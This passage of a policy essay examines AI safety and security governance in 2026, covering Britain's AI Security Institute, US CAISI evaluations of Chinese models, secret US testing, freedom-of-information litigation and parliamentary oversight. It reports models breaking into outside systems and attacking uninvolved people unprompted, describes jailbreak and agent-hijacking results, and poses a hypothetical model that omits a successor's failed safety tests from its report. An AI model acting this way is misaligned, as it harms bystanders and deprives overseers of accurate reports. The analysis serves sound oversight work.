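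Nearly three months later, on 29 November, AISI's directors made a broader argument in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Developers increasingly use AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the directors' warning that self-improvement without human involvement had therefore "come a lot closer in recent months". The directors stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

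The danger that the institute's leaders described in their letter can arise without a hostile user. This suggests that the security mandate had not led them to look only for malicious actors.

Burnham asked the institute to publish it the next day and adopted its central concern. He called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The same announcement cites another £500 million from the Budget, to be shared between testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It gives no breakdown, so it is unclear whether much or little of the money will fund alignment research.

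### When misalignment has to look like an attack

Defenders of the security mandate can reply that misalignment becomes a security problem once models break into companies by themselves, so a security agency will study it for its own reasons. The events of summer 2026 support this to a fair extent, since CNAS, British ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre all paid attention to models that nobody had told to attack.

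A break-in is an unusually visible kind of misalignment because it has a victim and leaves traces on a network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company looked for further incidents by searching about 481 million records of its models' activity, beginning with signs of internet access such as web addresses. It found none of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. The search was a sensible way to find break-ins, but it would miss a model that misbehaved without going online.

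Suppose a developer asks a model to help check whether its successor is safe. The model runs 40 tests, the successor fails two, and the model omits those two from its report. A security agency would have little reason to investigate, because the model has not broken into a network or stolen anything. Yet the directors' letter gives reason to worry about this kind of failure more than most break-ins, because developers increasingly rely on AI to build later systems. AISI studies related problems, including sabotage of safety research and models that tell users what they want to hear. A stricter security mandate could lead it to drop such work, and the loss could go unnoticed for some time.

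Waiting for an attack also means learning about problems late. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. AISI had published alignment tests of Claude models in November 2025, before any of the 2026 break-ins. It could do so because ministers had allowed it to work on alignment. In the DSIT letter about the institute's new name, Peter Kyle had included risks from the models themselves among those that "we cannot afford to ignore". If he had defined the institute's job as stopping attackers, the tests would have been harder to justify, at least until the summer of 2026.

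### Can neglecting safety weaken security?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that a government makes itself less secure when it relaxes safety standards for the sake of national security.

Their argument starts with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found formal risk analysis during the Cold War. He thought a society has to decide how much harm it will tolerate before asking whether a machine is safe. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. In a democracy, experts should only measure the risk, while elected representatives and regulators weigh it against the benefits. Starr also observed that armies and autocracies tend to put the welfare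 of the regime ahead of the individual's.

Khlaaf and West contend that nobody has settled how much risk from AI is acceptable, so AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have set their own limits. These groups cite a race with China and speculative threats to human existence to justify putting general-purpose models into military systems, though the models would fail older standards. They argue that this policy, meant to strengthen the country, leaves it more exposed because enemies can exploit the models' weaknesses and the models can make deadly mistakes.

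The last step of the argument is persuasive, and the evidence from 2026 makes it more so. A model that invents reasons to attack uninvolved people is a liability on a military network whoever the enemy is. The NSA is meant to judge how dangerous models are while its parent department hurries to deploy them, a situation in which standards slip. The point about limits also applies to the American process. The NSA's director sets a secret threshold for how well a model can hack, but the order sets none for how often a model may act against its instructions. AISI published the 60% and 0.3% figures without saying what rate would be tolerable.

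Other parts are weaker. Starr's approach needs reasonably stable failure rates for a known use. Engineers can measure these for a power station after enough years of operation, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its measured failure rate may depend on whether it detects that it is being tested. Khlaaf and West would answer that such a model should not be used in a weapons system until somebody can measure it properly. That seems right for weapons, but the rule is less practical for the office software and coding tools that armed forces also buy.

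Khlaaf and West are also too quick to treat worries about AI escaping human control as a pretext for building AI faster. Some companies may well use those worries that way. But people at AISI who share them ran the experiments that exposed Mythos 5's break-ins, and the results give a defence ministry a good reason to slow down. The break-ins fall far short of a threat to human existence, but they make unprompted misbehaviour hard to dismiss as speculation. By Khlaaf and West's argument, the NSA has a security reason to test both whether models obey their instructions and how well they can hack.

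## Does the security frame turn attention to foreign rivals and strain cooperation?

Khlaaf and West blame lax safety standards partly on talk of a race with China. The same rivalry has shaped what the US government tells the public about AI models. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, one of them with Britain's AISI. CAISI seems to have published no comparable report on an American model in that period.

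### What CAISI published about Chinese models

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI began with three from the developer DeepSeek, comparing them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI also checked how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones.

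Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". The evaluations are more qualified than his summary, and several results favour the Chinese models.

| Test and date of report | Chinese model | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | Reference models: 8% |
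| Hacking challenges, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking: 40% | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| School-level competition mathematics, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking: 93.1% | GPT-5: 91.8% |
| Harder hacking challenges, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 32% (estimated) | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| Progress in exploiting browser flaws, July 2026 | GLM-5.2: 21% | Mythos Preview: 57% |
| Browser exploits that let an attacker run any code, July 2026 | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |

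In its December report, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. CAISI also noted that few people had downloaded the model.

The May 2026 report shows why outside testing is useful. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. Its method, borrowed from exam design, treats models as students and tasks as questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from all the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260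 and V4 Pro 800, so V4 Pro should solve a task about 7% of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it half the time.

CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was also mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but it resisted attacks tailored to each model less well than closed American models did. The three 2026 reports did not include the test of party narratives.

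One comparison in the GLM-5.2 report favours the American models. To test safeguards, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers include in the public versions. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The set-up is realistic for a criminal who downloads the model, but less so for a firm that pays Z.ai to run it.

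Judging by their main findings, none of the five reports tested whether a Chinese model misbehaves without being asked to, though one might expect American officials worried about Chinese AI to want to know.

### Why so little on American models?

American models probably took up most of CAISI's testing, despite the gap in publication. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers and had published only three reports on Chinese models.

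An innocent explanation is that the agreements keep the results private. A developer that lends an unreleased model with its safeguards removed will not want the weaknesses in a public report. CAISI needs no agreement for most Chinese models, because their developers post them online for anyone to download. NIST says it renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. The new terms may be stricter.

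Researchers also have good reasons to publish on Chinese models in particular. China Economic Review (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31. Only nine of the models had results out by launch, though the companies may have run private tests. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Somebody should check such a model if, for example, an American hospital builds a service on it.

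But the agreements did not always prevent publication. In December 2024, two weeks after OpenAI released its o1 model, the American and British institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, published their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. US AISI reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. NSA experts had helped with those tests, so a security agency's involvement did not rule out publication either. The institutes had already published a similar evaluation of an Anthropic model, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. However, UK AISI withheld its biology results on o1.

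The innocent explanation therefore works for unreleased models and unfixed flaws, but it is weak for American models already on sale. CAISI already publishes scores for those models as comparisons in its reports on Chinese ones. The AI Action Plan offers a more direct explanation. It directed CAISI to assess both American and "adversary" systems but, according to NIST, to publish evaluations of the Chinese ones. CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the pause in its public reports either began after that or did not apply to Chinese models.

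As a result, buyers choosing a model get uneven information. They can read in a government report that DeepSeek's agents are easy to hijack. NIST has said that CAISI and AISI also found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, but it referred readers to the companies' own blogs for the improvements that followed, so the companies could decide how much to reveal.

### The order against foreign users

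On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's export control bureau directed Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted that the government cited national security but did not publish the directive. According to the Brennan Center, the loophole that apparently prompted the directive could have let foreign adversaries get around the models' limits on finding software flaws.

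Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding". According to LBC, it warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The point is fair, though Anthropic had just lost its best products and had an interest in making it. AISI's testers eventually get around every model's safeguards, so if one loophole justified a ban, few models would stay on the market.

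The order also treated a fault in a product as a foreign threat, even though a loophole that helps a Chinese spy helps an American criminal just as much. Kahn (2026) reported that the department had used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners. Officials took this approach because they could use export controls immediately but had no general power to recall an unsafe model.

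The harm to testing was short-lived. The order as written covered AISI's British staff, but the administration later lifted it, and by late July AISI was using Mythos 5 in its cyber tests. That same month, AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes could evidently still work together well, at least on a Chinese model.

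### Keeping new models from British testers

The next restriction affected AISI directly. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. An administration official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

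This makes some sense, because a new model may reveal flaws in American networks and each extra organization that holds it adds a chance of theft. But AISI belongs to an ally, has more money than CAISI, and has long experience of handling such models. AISI had failed to contain a cyber test in July, which would have been a better reason for caution than the companies' nationality, but the official's quoted remarks did not mention that failure.

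Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organizations and did not give it to AISI. The government's review, as far as outsiders know, concerned hacking ability. AISI also studies what models do unprompted, and its October study found that Mythos 5.1 attacked uninvolved people far less often than Mythos 5. If the request had stood, British testers might have had to wait much longer to establish that the newer model behaved better.

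On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration had not explained the change when the story appeared. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days without access, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The loss of access probably lasted a little longer, because Anthropic had already withheld its model when Politico broke the story. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI, which has no legal power to demand models, can no longer take early access for granted.

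Export officials issued the June order, and a White House cyber office made the September request. Neither restriction came from the classified testing process, so the strain on cooperation did not depend on moving the tests into the NSA. Both restrictions lasted only weeks. Any lasting damage is to planning, because British testers now have to prepare for the possibility that Washington will withdraw a model at short notice.

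### Do safety rules look like surrender?

A race with a foreign rival can also affect rules at home. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race. He sums up its logic as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that people can reasonably disagree about an ordinary policy, but once politicians make AI leadership a matter of national survival, lenient regulation looks like the only patriotic choice. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In submissions to the Trump administration, OpenAI argued that state-level AI rules could undermine national security, and Google called for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models.

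Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, though he has to infer it from public statements and revised rules. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in AI. In 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but it kept its security assessments and political censorship. If each country relaxes its rules because it fears the other, both can end up less safe without either gaining much.

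The Regulation Sacrifice makes strategic sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and winning without safeguards makes the country safer. Abiri thinks all three premises are false.

He cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. CAISI's later results suggest that this overstates the convergence. Scores bunch together when a test becomes easy, as on the mathematics benchmarks where American and Chinese models now both score above 90%. On harder tests of hacking and programming, the American models were still far ahead in 2026. In May, CAISI put the overall American lead at roughly eight months, and in July it judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as an American model from the previous December.

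A lead of that size also weakens the case against testing. To protect the lead, Trump rejected a 90-day government review of new models in May 2026 and then accepted one of up to 30 days. A 90-day delay would take up more than a third of an eight-month lead, while a 30-day delay would take up about an eighth. The actual loss would be smaller, because a developer can keep training its next model during the review.

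Some rules may even protect the American lead. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, requiring companies to guard their models better would slow China more than it would slow the companies.

Abiri's case that rules barely slow innovation is weaker. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, and his example of carmakers such as Tesla and BYD is poor evidence about software that changes every few months. Clear rules may well help companies plan, but a badly drafted one can stop a product overnight, as the government's June order against Anthropic did in the name of security.

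Abiri's strongest argument is that racing without safeguards makes a country less secure. He expects deregulation to help enemies spread disinformation, then to put biological weapons within more people's reach, and finally to produce systems nobody can control. He says this last outcome is guaranteed, which goes too far. Still, by late 2026, models from several American developers had broken into outside systems during tests. A country's own companies can cause that kind of damage whether or not they are ahead of China.

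A supporter of the race can reply that American rules do not bind Chinese developers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. This is a serious reply, but it mainly shows that American rules are not enough, not that the United States would be safer if its own models answered such questions as often.

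Later events also complicate Abiri's account. The administration that had dismissed safety rules as a threat to American leadership adopted classified testing in June 2026, after Mythos alarmed security officials. On 9 October its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. Officials who had seen oversight as surrender to China became more willing to accept it because they feared what the models could do.

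### When rivals share a fear

Defenders of the security frame make roughly this case. Enemies have often cooperated on a danger because they saw it as a security problem. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The two rivals still distrusted each other and kept building missiles. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Ordinary trade or science diplomacy would probably not have led the two presidents to discuss this.

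Wæver's example of détente suggests the opposite, since he thought the Cold War eased when governments stopped treating contact with the other side as a threat. The two views are compatible if the effect depends on what officials name as the threat. Cooperation looks naive when they name the rival, but the rival becomes a necessary partner when they name a war or a technology that neither side can control. Xi used both kinds of language at a meeting in April 2025, where he urged officials to master advanced chips and warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges".

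Britain's proposal for an international agreement on human control of AI is recent evidence for the defenders' view. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had just received a warning from AISI's directors that AI's abilities might outrun human control. A security institute's advice led him to propose cooperation that would include China, which belongs to the G20 but not to the international network of AI institutes.

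The compact is so far only a proposal, and Britain gives up less by making it than the United States or China would by accepting it. One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that governments can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but have no equally reliable way to see what a foreign company is training in a data centre. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list AI verification among the neglected subjects AISI could take on, and think AISI could be an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Independent checks are likely to be the hardest part of the compact to agree on. In September the United States was reluctant to let even British testers see its companies' newest models, and it would presumably be far more reluctant to admit inspectors acceptable to China.

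## What can the public and outside researchers still learn?

The US government published little about its tests of American AI models before June 2026 and has published less since. Officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports, and they have refused to release the framework under which companies submit new models. Britain's AISI still publishes detailed results, although British law would let it keep many of them secret.

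### What CAISI published before and after June 2026

CAISI's reports on Chinese models gave outsiders enough detail to dispute the findings. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine widely used public benchmarks and one internal test, in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. A university laboratory could rerun most of these tests.

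But CAISI kept most of its evaluations private. In May 2026 the Commerce Department also removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some of the loss of openness therefore came before President Trump's June order.

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented it. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo noted, and the government does not appear to have published the instruction.

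CAISI was still publishing in July, when it released reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. By 8 November, however, the Associated Press had reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models and later dropped it, or they may never have had a clear rule.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that CAISI's reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models and give other researchers something to build on. He also praised the NSA's expertise, so he evidently saw no conflict between classified tests and public reports.

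Ro Khanna (2026), the top Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary why officials had blocked the reports. He also complained that CAISI no longer published results on how much Chinese models repeat party propaganda. The June instruction probably did not cause that omission, because CAISI had already left the propaganda test out of its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

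### The unpublished framework

When the White House finished its testing framework in August, it would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right wrote to ask for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not published it.

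Some of the framework's contents leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing, summarizes press reports based on accounts from people briefed at White House meetings. According to these reports, the framework applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day government review, the developer's employees would have restricted access to the model. Officials would keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

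The restriction on employees could be a heavy burden, since a developer's staff normally keep using a new model while they prepare to release it. Researchers and smaller companies can't judge from a second-hand summary whether the burden is reasonable.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a US non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act from the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It also asked which companies were taking part and what law authorized the scheme. It sued all four agencies on 1 September.

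The group argued it was entitled to a fast answer, which the act promises to organizations that mainly spread information and can show an urgent need to inform the public. New models would pass through the review every few weeks or months, so an answer after a long court case would come too late. This worry was realistic, given that the Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that one US military command takes an average of 1,011 days to process a request. The Justice Department agreed to expedite one of the foundation's own requests, then estimated it would need another 620 days.

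On secrecy, Protect Democracy relied on the wording of Trump's order, which classifies only the benchmarking process, and quoted the White House official who had called the framework unclassified. Its *Complaint* (2026) expressly excludes the classified tests and the threshold, and asks only for information on the rules, the participants and how officials choose who gets early access.

In mid-September the science office released 132 pages. The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) found that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of a few people in the discussion (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories of record. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month, according to The Information's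 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

On 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office sent a refusal on behalf of all four defendants. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

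| Record | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order with legal discussion, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and here officials cited a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers legal advice, internal deliberation and communications with the president.

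The government has a plausible case for withholding the 28 messages, because it drew the partners' names from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence. Its case for withholding the framework is harder to follow. An official called the document unclassified in August, but by October the government claimed that releasing it would do "grave damage to national security". Officials can classify a document after somebody requests it, under stricter conditions than usual, so the two statements may not conflict. But the government also said in its letter that no part of the seven pages could be released separately, although companies had commented on a draft and the press had reported its main features.

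Exemption 5 protects debate before a decision, so courts are less willing to apply it to rules that an agency has adopted and uses. But under the same exemption, the government also cited the privilege for communications with the president, which can still apply after the decision. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November.

In the index, officials described the 28 messages as clearing partners for early access to "a covered model", so they had evidently treated at least one model as covered. The first message predates the finished framework by five weeks, so officials were already approving partners before they had final rules for doing so. The only record they listed on the scheme's legal authority is a draft written before Trump signed the order.

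### How American law treats the NSA

Protect Democracy sued civilian and White House offices, which was probably wise. The law ordinarily favours the person requesting records: the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explains that judges review a refusal afresh, read the exemptions narrowly and make the agency justify what it withholds. For classified material, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), has pointed to the requirement that an official with classification authority be able to identify or describe the damage disclosure could cause. In practice, judges defer heavily to these officials' predictions of harm.

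The NSA has additional protection from disclosure under Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, which provides that no law requires the agency to disclose its organization, functions, activities or staff names. Courts accept this as a protective statute under Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, so the NSA can withhold even unclassified information about its activities without showing that disclosure would cause harm.

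The NSA can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. In 2012 the same appeals court upheld such a reply to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that had asked about the agency's dealings with Google after hackers attacked the company. Someone who asked which AI models the NSA has tested would probably get the same reply.

If CAISI and the NSA each wrote an unclassified summary of a model's results on the same test, CAISI would find it harder to withhold its summary. It would need to show that the summary contained, for example, a company's trade secrets, and would normally have to foresee some harm from releasing it. The NSA would only need to show that its summary concerned the agency's activities. Moving a test from CAISI to the NSA therefore reduces what outsiders can learn, even if nobody classifies anything.

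### How British law treats AISI

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not apply to GCHQ, MI5 or MI6. AISI is part of a government department, so people can send it requests, which the department must normally answer within 20 working days. If ministers moved AISI's work into GCHQ, people could no longer use the Act to request information about it.

Two sections of the Freedom of Information Act matter most while AISI remains civilian. Section 23 exempts information that an intelligence agency supplied, directly or indirectly, or that relates to one. The exemption is absolute, so officials need not weigh the public interest or show that release would do harm. Section 24 exempts other information where national security requires it, but officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure against the case for secrecy. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence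 that either exemption applies, though a requester can challenge it before a tribunal.

Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act applies whichever public body holds the information. For example, AISI might test a model on 50 hacking tasks, ten of them written by the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. If a researcher asked for the tasks and scores, AISI could withhold those ten without further justification. For the other 40, it would need another exemption and would usually have to weigh the public interest. Because the overall score covers both sets, officials could argue that it partly derives from GCHQ's material and withhold it too.

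Officials may also cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives without revealing which one applies. This hides from the requester whether an intelligence agency was involved, which helps GCHQ but makes the refusal hard to contest.

AISI's 2025 name change did not alter these rules. But its ties with the security agencies have grown, and each borrowed test or joint project adds to the information that section 23 covers. AISI could limit this gradual effect by keeping GCHQ's contributions in separate files and calculating separate scores.

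### The case for secret tests

A test can become useless if developers have seen the tasks. They could train a model on them, or the tasks could end up in its training data by accident, and its score would rise without the model getting better at hacking. Under the American order, a company might prefer a low score, because a high one can lead to a label and a 30-day review. If it knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail them.

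Publication can also help attackers. If testers announce in May that a model on sale can take over a common factory controller, and the manufacturer needs until August to fix the controller, criminals who read the announcement have three months to use that model on unrepaired machines. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok (2026) opposes the order's secrecy but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

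Confidentiality may also make companies more willing to let outsiders test their models, but companies seem to tolerate a fair amount of publicity. OpenAI kept working with the American and British institutes after they published their results on o1. In August 2026, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report on its models' attack on Hugging Face. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' activity.

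Protect Democracy contrasts that openness with the government's silence. In its complaint, the group points out that evaluators trying to prevent another such attack cannot know whether the official review tests for one.

### What outsiders cannot check

Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, argues that the order keeps outsiders from learning what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. By outsiders she means small AI companies, academics, journalists and many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure. Even some of a model's own developers may lack the clearance to see its result.

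She compares this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where governments publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts or journalists can later examine. The comparison is imperfect, because publishing a drug trial does not make the drug more dangerous. The comparison works better for procedure, since drug regulators protect trade secrets but still publish what a company must prove.

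Hickok also warns that officials could use the process to favor some companies over others. There is no public evidence that anyone has manipulated the threshold, but the risk is plausible because in August Judge Rita Lin found that Pentagon officials had retaliated against Anthropic in the name of security.

The order does not suspend the Freedom of Information Act, and Protect Democracy's lawsuit did at least produce an index. She therefore goes too far when she writes that nobody can use freedom of information requests to get the criteria or results. But by early November, Protect Democracy had not obtained one readable page of the framework.

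### Questions, thresholds, names and scores

These arguments apply to different information. The case for keeping the exact test items secret is very strong, and Hickok's concerns do not require anyone to publish them. School examiners, for example, keep next year's questions secret but explain what the exam covers.

Whether to publish the threshold is harder to decide. A precise number, such as 14 tasks out of 20, could tempt a developer to hold its model's score at 13. A description in words would reveal much less. For example, officials could define a covered model as one that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. AISI and CAISI came close to this when they reported how many steps of a simulated network attack Kimi K3 had completed. With such a description, developers would know roughly what to expect, and critics could argue that the threshold is too high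 or too low.

A list of tested models can reveal a company's plans before a release, but this is no longer a reason for secrecy once the model is on sale. Criminals might seek out a model labeled "covered", though a hospital's security staff could equally use the label as a warning. The names of trusted partners deserve more protection because a thief could use them to find an unreleased model, while the criteria for choosing partners could be published without that risk.

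Long-term secrecy is hardest to justify for summary results, because criminals can test a released model themselves. Delaying publication makes sense while someone repairs a particular flaw, but the delay can have an end date.

Outsiders need both the threshold and the results to detect favouritism. Suppose two companies' models solve the same share of the secret tasks, and the NSA labels only the model from the company whose chief executive has criticized the president. Anyone who could see the threshold and the two scores would notice. If outsiders could see only the scores, officials could reply that the models differed in some way that mattered to the threshold.

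### What AISI publishes and withholds

| Information | AISI | CAISI before June 2026 | Classified US process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Publishes some benchmarks and free testing software | Mostly used public benchmarks in its Chinese reports | Secret |
| Threshold | Sets none | Set none | Secret |
| Models tested | Names many of those it reports on | Named those it reported on | Undisclosed |
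| Results | Publishes many, including some that embarrass American developers | Published few on American models | Goes to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

AISI has become more open about which models it tests. Its first technical post on model tests, in May 2024, referred to the five models by colours, so readers could not tell which company had made which. By October 2026 it was naming Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in its least flattering findings. Neither developer is publicly known to have withdrawn access in response, which is some evidence against the view that candour leads companies to stop cooperating.

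AISI withholds more where the details could help someone cause mass harm, as with its biology results for o1. It reports how long its testers needed to break a model's safeguards, but not the technique that worked. Outsiders can usually tell roughly what is missing from a report, but not how many models AISI has tested without reporting on them, or whether a developer persuaded it to leave something out.

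No statute requires AISI to publish anything. A minister could halt its reports with an instruction like the one CAISI received. Researchers would then have to rely on freedom of information requests, and section 23 would block the release of anything that came from GCHQ.

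## Can elected legislatures oversee the work?

Legislators, unlike researchers and campaigners, can call officials in and question them. British MPs did so repeatedly in 2026. One afternoon in October, they publicly questioned four AI companies, AISI's director and his department's most senior official. Members of Congress asked why CAISI, the American testing centre, had gone quiet, but there is no public sign that they got an answer.

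### How Parliament divides the work

AISI is part of a government department, so it answers to Parliament through a minister. Select committees of backbench MPs examine each department's spending, policy and administration. They can call for documents and witnesses, usually hold their hearings in public, and publish the evidence. But their power over the government is limited, because civil servants give evidence on their minister's behalf and ministers can refuse to answer if they think doing so would harm national security.

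The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees GCHQ, including its National Cyber Security Centre. The Prime Minister nominates the ISC's nine members from both Houses of Parliament after consulting the leader of the opposition. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, they can read secret papers and question the heads of the intelligence agencies in private.

The same Act limits what the ISC can learn and publish. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from it. It can usually investigate a particular operation only if the operation is over and is of significant national interest. The ISC must send each report to the Prime Minister before publishing it, and the Prime Minister can remove anything they consider damaging to the agencies' work. The ISC marks these cuts with asterisks, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

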